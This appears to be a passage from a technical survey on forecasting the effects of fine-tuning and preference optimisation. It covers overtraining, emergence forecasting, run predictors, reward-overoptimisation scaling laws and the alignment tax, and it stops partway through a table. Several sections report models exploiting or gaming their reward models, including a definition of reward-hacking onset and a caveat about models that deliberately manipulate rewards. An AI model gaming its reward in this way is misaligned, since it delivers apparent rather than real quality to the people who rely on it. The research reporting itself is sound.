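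To see how the benefit depends on size, they tuned models with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on about 40 tasks, then tested them on unseen tasks that involved commonsense reasoning, answering questions from memory, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Instruction tuning substantially improved the two largest models on the unseen tasks and made the three smaller ones worse. A forecaster with results only up to 8 billion parameters would have predicted the wrong direction of the effect at 68 billion.

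Wei and colleagues suggest that learning 40 tasks used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had capacity left to learn how to follow instructions in general, but they did not test this explanation. The paper reports a single learning rate and number of training steps for all its models, so these settings may have suited the larger ones better.

Later work suggests that instruction tuning has no fixed minimum size below which it stops helping. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2022) found that it raised average scores on held-out benchmarks for every Flan-T5 model, the smallest of which has 80 million parameters, and for an 8-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM. The paper used about 1,800 tasks instead of 40, included examples with written reasoning, and tested on different benchmarks. T5 also has a different architecture from FLAN's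 base model, though PaLM's is similar to it. We can't tell which of these differences removed the harm, but the results show that the harm was specific to a particular training recipe and set of tests.

The effect of instruction tuning depends on the type of task as well as the size of the model. Even at 137 billion parameters, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks, most of which resemble finishing a sentence. The model had already learned to do that in pre-training, so the instructions added little. A forecaster should predict results separately for each kind of task, and run at least one trial close to the target size before trusting the direction of a trend.

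### When more pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

The joint law predicts that every additional pre-training token lowers the loss after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fitted this version of the law to a one-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 84 to 283 billion tokens. Developers now train some models of that size on more than ten times as many tokens, and the prediction can fail at that scale.

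Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned public checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. They treated each checkpoint the same way apart from the learning rate, which they chose to give that checkpoint its best result on the fine-tuning task, and they averaged three runs. The base model improved throughout pre-training. But after instruction tuning on the Anthropic-HH dataset, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one at 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on ARC, the multiple-choice science test. Its results matched those of a checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

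Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining" and report that it begins in OLMo-1B at about 2.5 trillion tokens. The effect depended on the task. When they trained the model to answer questions about images, its score on that task did not decline, but its scores on some text benchmarks did.

The public checkpoints come from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints differ from the earlier ones in learning rate as well as in the number of training tokens. To remove this confound, the team pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run.

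Springer and colleagues first added random noise to the parameters of these models. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pre-training, an effect they call progressive sensitivity. Early in pre-training, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so perplexity after adding noise still falls. Later, the damage from noise grows faster than the base model improves, and perplexity after adding noise starts to rise. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

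They also derive the effect mathematically for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its data one at a time from the largest to the smallest. If σ is the size of the newest feature, d the network's width and γ the scale of the noise, learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

The σ² term is the benefit of learning the feature, and the 2dγ²σ term is the harm from adding another feature that noise can disturb. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of size 0.3 raises the loss after noise by at least 0.06. The large early features are worth learning, but once the remaining ones are smaller than 2dγ², further pre-training makes the disturbed model worse.

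A lower learning rate in fine-tuning changes the parameters less and can delay the decline, but it can also leave the model worse at the new task. With the best learning rate for the fine-tuning task, longer pre-training eventually made the small models worse at that task for two of the six datasets and worse on ordinary web text for four. Whether overtraining does harm therefore depends on how quickly the best learning rate falls as pre-training gets longer.

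No such decline appeared in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B's decline began near 2,500. If this ratio determines the onset, which nobody has established, a 7B model would reach it at about 17 trillion tokens. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, would be close to that ratio. The Tiny-SFT scores described earlier kept rising up to 11.5 trillion tokens, but that model has 30 billion parameters, so its ratio is much lower. For a small, heavily trained model, a developer can fine-tune several late checkpoints and compare them instead of assuming that the last is best.

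### Overtraining when a model gets many attempts

A 2026 study by Roberts, Cho and colleagues, *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asks a different question about overtraining. Springer and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and added tokens. Roberts and colleagues fix the training compute, so that a developer pays for more tokens by making the model smaller. They also fix the compute for answering each question, and a smaller model then gets more attempts. With N parameters, D tokens and k attempts, one version of their law is

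L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

where L is the average of −log(pass@k) and the constants are separate from those in the fine-tuning law. The limits are 6ND for training compute and 2Nk for each token of the answer. With the answering budget they use, a model with 37 million parameters gets about 27 attempts and one with 901 million gets one.

They fitted the law to 106 checkpoints with 5 to 901 million parameters. Under these limits, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints on the training sets of three question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the best models' pass@k after supervised fine-tuning, with model sizes in brackets.

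| Benchmark | Best overtrained model | Best model with a conventional token count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 2.6% (37M) | 0.38% (901M) |
| SciQ | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |
| ARC-Easy | 8.2% (37M) | 3.4% (455M) |

Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the recommended amount of overtraining, which Roberts and colleagues consider consistent with the finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. The two studies are compatible because an overtrained small model can lose some quality in fine-tuning and still do better with 27 attempts than a larger model with one.

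That advantage is useful only if something can pick out the right answer among the attempts, as tests can for code. For a chat user who sees one response, the relevant measure is pass@1, which the table doesn't compare. All the models are tiny by current standards. The team also tested them only on the tasks they were fine-tuned for, so the results don't address the loss of other abilities that Springer and colleagues saw. Work on RL, covered later, finds benefits from longer pre-training.

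### Fine-tuning small models to forecast larger ones

On some benchmarks, models score no better than guessing until they reach a certain level of pre-training, and then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. A scaling law fitted only to scores from before that point would predict that models never improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to forecast where the improvement begins.

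They describe each model by its pre-training loss, L, and its score by a line with a bend in it:

score = a · max(E − L, 0) + b

While the loss is above E, the score stays at its floor, b. As the loss falls below E, the score rises with slope a. The forecaster wants to know E for a base model prompted with only a few worked examples.

Fine-tuning on the task moves the bend. A model too weak to do the task from a prompt may manage it after fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning examples let still weaker models succeed. Snell and colleagues found that the bend follows

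E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune checkpoints of a small model on subsets of the task's training data, going down to a few hundred examples.
2. Fit the bent line and the formula for E(D) to all the scores together.
3. Set D to the number of examples in the prompt, and calculate E.
4. Use an ordinary scaling law for pre-training loss to find how large a model would reach that loss.

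With invented constants k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.8, and natural logarithms, the bend is at a loss of 2.23 with 5,000 examples and 2.11 with 500. Extrapolating to a prompt with five examples gives 1.88. A small model with a loss of 2.0 therefore fails when prompted but succeeds after fine-tuning, and the formula estimates that prompting will be enough once further pre-training lowers the loss to 1.88.

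Snell and colleagues made the forecasts using checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open family of models, and checked them on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They tested two sets of questions (MMLU and CommonsenseQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). All four forecasts of E were within 0.1 of the true value. They also left out the later checkpoints to measure how early the method works. On MMLU and GSM8K, it worked with models trained with about a quarter of the compute of the first model to show the ability, but it needed about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA.

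In a further experiment with Llama 2, the method predicted that the bend for APPS, a hard programming benchmark, would occur at a loss 0.15 below that of the 70-billion-parameter model. The team converted this loss to a model size of about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. On the same conversion, an error of 0.1 in loss could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two or more. Nobody can check the APPS forecast, because Meta did not train a Llama 2 model of that size.

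The forecast is for a prompted base model, so it doesn't directly predict the effect of post-training, though the fine-tuned curves come closer to doing so. Models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters that had the same pre-training loss scored about the same after fine-tuning, so checkpoints of a small model can indicate how well a larger one will do after the same fine-tuning. For an evaluator worried about a dangerous ability, the bend in the curve for models fine-tuned on plenty of data is the more cautious threshold, since someone with that data could obtain the ability from a weaker model.

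Snell and colleagues warn that the method may fail for tasks that combine many skills, such as acting as an agent, because fine-tuning on a limited set of examples may not teach them all. It may also fail for models that have a different architecture or were trained to imitate a larger model, since such models could have different abilities at the same pre-training loss.

### Predicting individual runs with TuneAhead

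After choosing a model, a developer still has to choose the fine-tuning data and settings. Some combinations will damage the model, and the developer would like to know which ones before doing full runs. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a predictor for this purpose from more than 1,300 completed LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run combined a dataset with a set of training settings, and the predictor estimates the model's MMLU score after the run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so these runs fine-tuned it further.

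The predictor uses 24 features of each planned run. Fourteen describe the data, including its size, the share of near-duplicates, the variety of its wording and its perplexity under a reference model. The other ten come from running the first 100 training steps with the planned settings, and include how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how far the parameters move. A set of decision trees trained on past runs then predicts the final score from these features.

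The table shows results on 370 runs left out of the predictor's training. Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of the errors, with extra weight on large ones.

| Method | Root-mean-square error, points | Within 3 points of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the probe's loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8% |
| Features of the data only | 3.50 | 49.3% |
| Features of the probe only | 3.38 | 55.6% |
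| Small models' scores plus features of the data (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8% |
| TuneAhead, all 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1% |

Both kinds of feature clearly help, but a longer probe adds little. Lengthening the probe from 100 to 200 steps raised the share of predictions within 2 points from 82.5% to only 82.8%.

All the runs start from the same model, so predicting the final score is the same as predicting the gain, and differences between starting scores can't inflate the method's measured accuracy. However, bad runs can still make the method look more accurate. Even the straight-line method's predictions have a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores, because those scores vary so widely. Its error and R² of 0.81 imply that the true scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points. Fewer than half of the test runs scored above 50% on MMLU, and one run in the study ended at 20.2%, below the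 25% expected from guessing. Much of TuneAhead's accuracy may therefore come from recognising runs that go badly wrong, which is easier than choosing between good ones.

The screening results support this. In screening, the developer sets a minimum score and carries out only the runs that TuneAhead predicts will reach it. The last column is calculated from the reported figures.

| Minimum score | Runs that truly reach it | Runs carried out | Compute saved | Good runs kept | Share of runs carried out that are good |
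|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 51.6% | 96.0% | 97% |
| 55% | 38.2% | 36.1% | 58.4% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 65% | 19.1% | 17.7% | 77.3% | 88.0% | 95% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 8.8% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 28% |

At a minimum of 55%, the developer avoids nearly all the failures and rejects about one good run in eighteen. At 70%, most of the runs that pass the screen are not good enough, and the figures are based on only about 11 good runs. TuneAhead is therefore better for stopping bad runs than for finding the best one.

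The savings account for the probes, each about 5% of a full run, but not for the past runs used to build the predictor. About 930 of the 1,300 runs were available for building it. At a saving of 58.4% per candidate, a developer would have to screen about 1,600 new candidates to offset those runs. A large laboratory might already have that many past runs, but most teams would have to do them first.

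Changing the base model means repeating much of this work. Luo and colleagues built separate predictors for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 400 runs, and Qwen2-0.5B, with 450. The typical errors rose to 5.02 and 3.75 points, and only about three quarters of predictions were within 3 points. These results show that the same features are useful for other models, but not that a predictor trained on one model works on another. Luo and colleagues say that a substantially different model may need new runs for calibration. They tested only LoRA, with a modest range of settings.

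TuneAhead also reports which features lowered a prediction. For the run that ended at 20.2%, these included an unstable loss and a high share of near-duplicates. After the team lowered the learning rate, changed other optimiser settings and cleaned the data, the score rose to 48.7%. The team made all the changes together, so the result doesn't show which mattered.

### How long the probe needs to be

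A hundred steps are enough for MMLU with this model, but other tasks may need more. A companion paper from June 2026, *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, by Luo, Wang and Tang, explains why. It splits the expected squared error of the best possible prediction after c steps of probing into two parts:

error(c) = I + V(c)

The term I is the error that would remain even if the forecaster had watched the whole run. Like the noise ceiling described earlier, it limits every predictor. V(c) is the additional error from seeing only the first c steps. The paper argues that, once training settles into a regular phase, V(c) can't fall faster than a power law, K · c^(−α), where K and α depend on the task and the training method.

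The exponent α has a large effect on the error. Suppose K is 100 squared points, I is 1, and the probe runs for 100 steps. If α is 1, V is 1 and the typical error is √2, or 1.4 points. If α is 0.25, V is 32 and the typical error is 5.7 points. Doubling the probe to 200 steps would then reduce V by only 16%.

If V(c) follows the power law exactly, the best length for a probe is

c* = (αK / (γλ))^(1/(α+1))

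where λ is the cost of one step and γ is how much extra squared error the developer would accept to save one unit of cost. At that length, one more step costs exactly as much as the reduction in error is worth.

To estimate how uncertainty falls in practice, Luo, Wang and Tang repeated fine-tuning 1,500 times with different random seeds for each task and probe length. They used the variation in results between repeats as a proxy for prediction error. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, the uncertainty disappeared after a few steps, so features of the data were nearly enough to predict the result. On GSM8K, it fell slowly because training often went through long plateaus, and short probes gave unstable predictions. For tasks with noisy or ambiguous labels, most of the uncertainty was in I, and no length of probe helped much.

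TuneAhead's published accuracy comes mainly from MMLU and TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions. The GSM8K result is a reason to expect larger errors from a 100-step probe when fine-tuning is meant to improve reasoning. Luo, Wang and Tang add that a task's behaviour may change with the model family or training settings, so a developer who switches to a new base model would have to recheck the probe's length as well as rebuild the predictor.

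## Forecasting the reward gained by preference optimisation

Preference optimisation is harder to forecast than supervised fine-tuning because of reward overoptimisation. The reward model's score almost always keeps rising during training, but true quality usually rises for a while and then falls. A forecaster therefore needs to predict how high true quality will get and how far training can go before quality starts to fall.

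### A model in place of human judges

Tracking true quality throughout many training runs would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the score from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true quality of a response. A language model generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the better one in each pair. The team then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

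Gao and colleagues optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways and recorded how the gold score changed. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's parameters. RL uses the proxy's scores to train the language model.

In both cases, they measured the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these laws:

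- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. The a term describes the early improvement, and the b term describes how quickly errors in the proxy cancel it.

The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n law than for the RL law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000 and only then collected results up to n = 60,000, which the law predicted well. They chose the RL form after trying several alternatives on the data, and it can't hold at the very start of training because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

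### Where each curve peaks

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For RL, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these distances into the laws gives each peak score.

| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b · e^(a/b − 1) |
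| Value of d at which the gain is back to zero | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is where the maximum occurs, not its height.)

The next table uses invented constants: a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.24 for RL.

| KL divergence | d | Responses needed for best-of-n | Gold gain, best-of-n | Gold gain, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
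| 1 | 1.00 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60,000 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| 20 | 4.47 | Over a billion | – | 1.08 |
| 50 | 7.07 | – | – | 0.92 |

The reward gained from best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to drawing 147 responses. Drawing 60,000 would take about 400 times the work and give a worse result. The gain from RL peaks at a divergence of 20 and falls to zero by a divergence of about 148.

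In the experiments too, RL used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and reached a higher gold score at its peak. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide to the right budget for the other. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in RL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that reaches d = 2 after 400 steps should reach the peak in this example, at d = 4.48, after about 900 steps.

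To fit the RL law, a forecaster can divide each measured gain by d. Since R/d = a − b·log d, the results should lie on a straight line when plotted against log d. In the example, gains of 0.60 at d = 1 and 0.87 at d = 2 are enough to determine both constants. But the distance at which the gain peaks depends exponentially on a/b, so small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If the second gain were measured as 0.92 instead of 0.87, the fitted b would be about 0.20, and the forecast would put the peak at a KL divergence of about 51 with a gain of 1.45. A developer who trained that far would get a gain of only 0.91, less than the 1.08 available at a divergence of 20. Measuring at several distances, including some where the curve is already flattening, would make the forecast much more reliable.

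### Reward-model size and the KL penalty

The constants changed smoothly as the proxy reward model grew. For best-of-n, both a and b followed roughly logarithmic trends in the number of parameters. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, while b fell with size. A forecaster can therefore fit the constants on small reward models and extrapolate to a larger one. A lower b makes the peak higher and moves it further out. In the example, reducing b from 0.24 to 0.20 raises the best possible gain from 1.08 to 1.48.

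Gao and colleagues attribute the constants a and b to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance. Then half of any increase in the proxy score is real, and the other half comes from selecting responses whose noise happens to be high. This kind of error slows the improvement, which affects a, but it can't make the gold score fall. The fall probably comes from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies seem to make fewer of these errors, which would explain their lower b.

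The team ran most of its RL experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, and a stronger penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance. The penalty therefore had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It also allowed a higher proxy score at the same distance, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality.

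Gao and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for other training settings. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states instead that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance, though training may need more steps to reach that distance. A forecaster who plans to change the penalty should check whether runs with different penalties fall on the same curve.

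Developers can also collect new comparisons partway through a run and train a new reward model on them. If a and b stay constant and the distances of the rounds add up, splitting a run into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the gain. In the example, three rounds would add 1.18 and more than double the gain. The formula predicts that every extra round increases the gain, but Gao and colleagues recognise that this can't continue indefinitely. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but improvements began to level off after three rounds.

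### DPO and related methods

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model. They also tested two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions on the same kind of preference pairs. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs and seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they used the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to a human-written one.

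DPO, IPO and SLiC all produced the same rise and fall in performance. With weak KL penalties, models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as they moved further from the starting model. DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO was less prone to overoptimisation. DPO and SLiC also produced similar curves with another model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

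The RL law fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, did about as well. The two curves separate at large distances, so the data give little basis for forecasting how fast quality falls well past the peak. Each win rate also comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 points near 50%. A forecaster could detect a large decline in such data but not locate the peak precisely.

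Among models of the same size, neither DPO's training loss nor its accuracy at telling preferred responses from rejected ones had a clear relationship with the win rate. This is because the loss depends only on the responses in the pairs. Suppose the data contain two contradictory judgements, one preferring response A to B and the other preferring B to A. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model does too. Such a model could give each of them half the probability, or it could give nearly all of it to a third response that appears in no comparison. A developer therefore has to generate responses at intermediate checkpoints and have someone judge them.

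The curve also depends on the exact algorithm. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that a version of DPO that reweights the training examples showed no overoptimisation under weak KL regularisation and stayed much closer to the starting model. Constants fitted to ordinary DPO would have wrongly predicted a decline.

### Larger language models

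Gao and colleagues trained two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If this holds more widely, a forecaster could find the best KL budget on a small model and reuse it on a larger one, though the larger model would gain less.

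Larger models also gained less in a study of newer models. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) applied RLHF to models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. With a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell steadily from 4.4% for the smallest model to 1.9% for the largest. This trend is in the same direction as Gao's law but can't confirm it, because the study measured gains on benchmarks instead of gold reward. Hou and colleagues suggest that errors in the reward model may limit RLHF. Larger models also start with fewer problems left to solve, which may explain part of the decline.

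A better reward model helped a little. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the average over five benchmarks was 50.7 before RLHF, 52.3 after training against a 9-billion-parameter reward model and 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. A laboratory that moves to a larger language model without improving its reward model may therefore not get the same gain.

DPO showed a different pattern in experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. The one-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to overoptimise almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimised less, and hardly at all with IPO. One likely reason is that DPO uses the language model's own probabilities as an implicit reward model, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model. Larger reward models were more robust in Gao's experiments.

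### How many comparisons the reward model needs

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers want to know how much collecting more would help. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons and improved after that. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times made no difference. The coefficients a and b did not change smoothly enough with the number of comparisons to fit a formula.

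Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The formula combines two limits. The first is that a model that moves only K from its starting point can't concentrate on the very best responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). This matches the early part of Gao's curves, where the gain is roughly proportional to d. The second limit comes from the amount of data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. At best, the model can learn from the comparisons which of these scores highest, and the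 highest of N draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 3.26σ with 10,000 comparisons and to 3.90σ with 100,000. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the limit by only 20%.

The best KL budget is roughly where the two limits meet, so it should grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons would justify adding about 2.3 to the budget. The increase might be only half that, because Aouad and colleagues prove that a procedure whose budget grows like log(p√M) can come close to the limit. Nobody can measure p directly, so a developer would have to find the best budget for one dataset by experiment, then use the formula to adjust it for a larger one.

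The team tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold gain over a range of best-of-n settings, up to n = 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the returns from extra comparisons diminish fast.

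The shape is less certain, because a curve in log M explained 99.0%. For the smallest proxy, the difference between the two logarithmic curves was not statistically significant, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. √(log M) fitted the larger proxies better. The choice matters for extrapolation. For an increase from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million, √(log M) predicts a further improvement equal to 59% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000, and log M predicts 74%.

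These fits test how high the peak is for each amount of data, but not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so the advice on setting the budget is based mainly on the theory. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses that imitates RL. They leave tests with human judgements and actual training to future work.

### What the reward laws leave out

Measuring reward with a gold reward model may understate the problem. In Gao's experiments, the gold and proxy models shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may share mistakes that people would notice. A language model that exploited a shared mistake would raise both scores, and the increase would count as a real improvement. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by using a gold model and proxies from different families. Human judgements also contain errors, since people sometimes choose a response that only appears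 to do what they want.

Large runs with real reward models show a similar rise and fall, though without a formula. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance in which overall test scores peaked at about 3,500 steps and then declined. Adding five million prompts to the original million did not improve the result. The new prompts were for the RL stage and included no new human comparisons, so they did not correct the reward model. On about 90% of them, the reward model rated the trained model's response above a strong reference answer. The team read the responses and found that many were worse than the reference, and that those with the highest scores exploited the reward model most severely.

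A smooth curve may also fail to predict when a model starts exploiting its reward in a specific way. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of sampled responses exploit the reward. A starting model that exploited the reward more often could take longer to reach onset than one that rarely did, and the same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the models they studied could not do.

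An accurate forecast of gold reward doesn't predict scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so a developer who cares about those abilities has to forecast them separately. In experiments by Hou and colleagues, the training reward rose steadily, while scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench improved quickly at first and then barely changed. The reward was not strongly correlated with benchmark results, and some benchmark scores can fall during preference training.

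## Forecasting the capabilities lost or kept under preference optimisation

Preference optimisation can raise the reward while making a model worse at translation, reading comprehension or producing output that other software can parse. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for capability lost in training a model to behave as people prefer. In reward overoptimisation, by contrast, responses get worse by the standard the reward was meant to capture. The same run often improves performance on some tasks and worsens it on others, so a forecast of the tax has to specify which tasks it covers.

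### The losses in InstructGPT

The classic example is InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied SFT and then RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 at three sizes, mostly using prompts from OpenAI's customers. The table shows how much scores changed between GPT-3 and the model after RLHF when the test prompts included worked examples. SQuADv2, QuAC and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the ending that makes sense from several options.

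| Change in points | 1.3B | 6B | 175B | 175B with pre-training data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | −10.8 | −10.0 | −17.8 | +0.2 |
| French to English translation | −9.7 | −5.5 | −13.4 | −3.2 |
| QuAC | −4.2 | −1.2 | −9.4 | +1.6 |
| DROP | −3.8 | −3.0 | −7.5 | −1.9 |
| HellaSwag | −2.0 | −0.6 | −3.2 | +2.9 |

Other scores rose. The 175B model gained 9.7 points on RTE, which tests whether one statement follows from another. On TruthfulQA, its share of truthful and informative answers rose from 25% to 75%.

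To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the model for continuing to predict pre-training text:

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · average log-probability of pre-training text

They found that γ = 27.8 worked well at all three sizes. As the last column shows, the extra term removed the 175B model's losses on three of the tests and about three quarters of the loss on the other two. People liked the responses about as much as before. But on DROP without worked examples, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 with ordinary RLHF and was only 15.2 with the extra term. Mixing in pre-training data also doubled the training time and undid some of the improvement in truthfulness. With one TruthfulQA prompt, the share of truthful and informative answers was 59% after ordinary RLHF and 32% with the extra data.

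In the 1.3B model, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 100 times its default lowered the reward and still left performance losses on SQuADv2 and DROP. One likely reason is that the penalty measures change in the model only on the RLHF prompts, which are very different from these tests. A small KL divergence during training is therefore weak evidence that other capabilities have been kept.

The length of the run also matters. When the team trained the 1.3B model for twice as long, with pre-training data mixed in throughout, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

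### Does size explain the tax?

The largest InstructGPT model lost the most on all five tests in the table, but the 6B model lost the least, so the tax did not grow steadily with size. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported nearly the opposite pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). RLHF lowered their small models' scores on a wide range of tests, while their 13B and 52B models improved when prompted without worked examples and held steady when prompted with them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no change on multiple-choice exam questions, where the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%.

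Size alone can't explain these results. If larger models simply lost less capability, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters should have done at least as well as a model with 52 billion. The best evidence comes from the InstructGPT experiment, where changing the training recipe at a fixed 175 billion parameters turned a loss of 17.8 points into a gain of 0.2. The studies also used different preference data, training methods and tests, any of which could explain the disagreement. Worked examples don't seem to explain it, since without them the largest InstructGPT model lost even more on SQuADv2 (20.6 points).

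GPT-4's flat exam average also doesn't rule out lost capabilities. An average can stay level while scores in some subjects rise and others fall, and multiple-choice questions can't detect a loss in translation or in following a format. The same report showed that GPT-4's confidence in its answers matched its accuracy much less closely after post-training.

### What DPO changed in Olmo 3

A fairer test of the effect of size is to compare two models trained with nearly the same recipe. Ettinger and colleagues publish scores for Olmo 3 Think at 7 and 32 billion parameters after SFT, after DPO and after RL. The table covers their whole evaluation suite, sorted by the change in the 32B model's score from DPO. The last column gives the 32B model's score at its first release, after RL.

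| Benchmark | 32B, before → after DPO | Change, 32B | Change, 7B | 32B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 → 78.6 | +9.5 | +6.7 | 74.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 → 81.9 | +6.1 | +7.3 | 83.5 |
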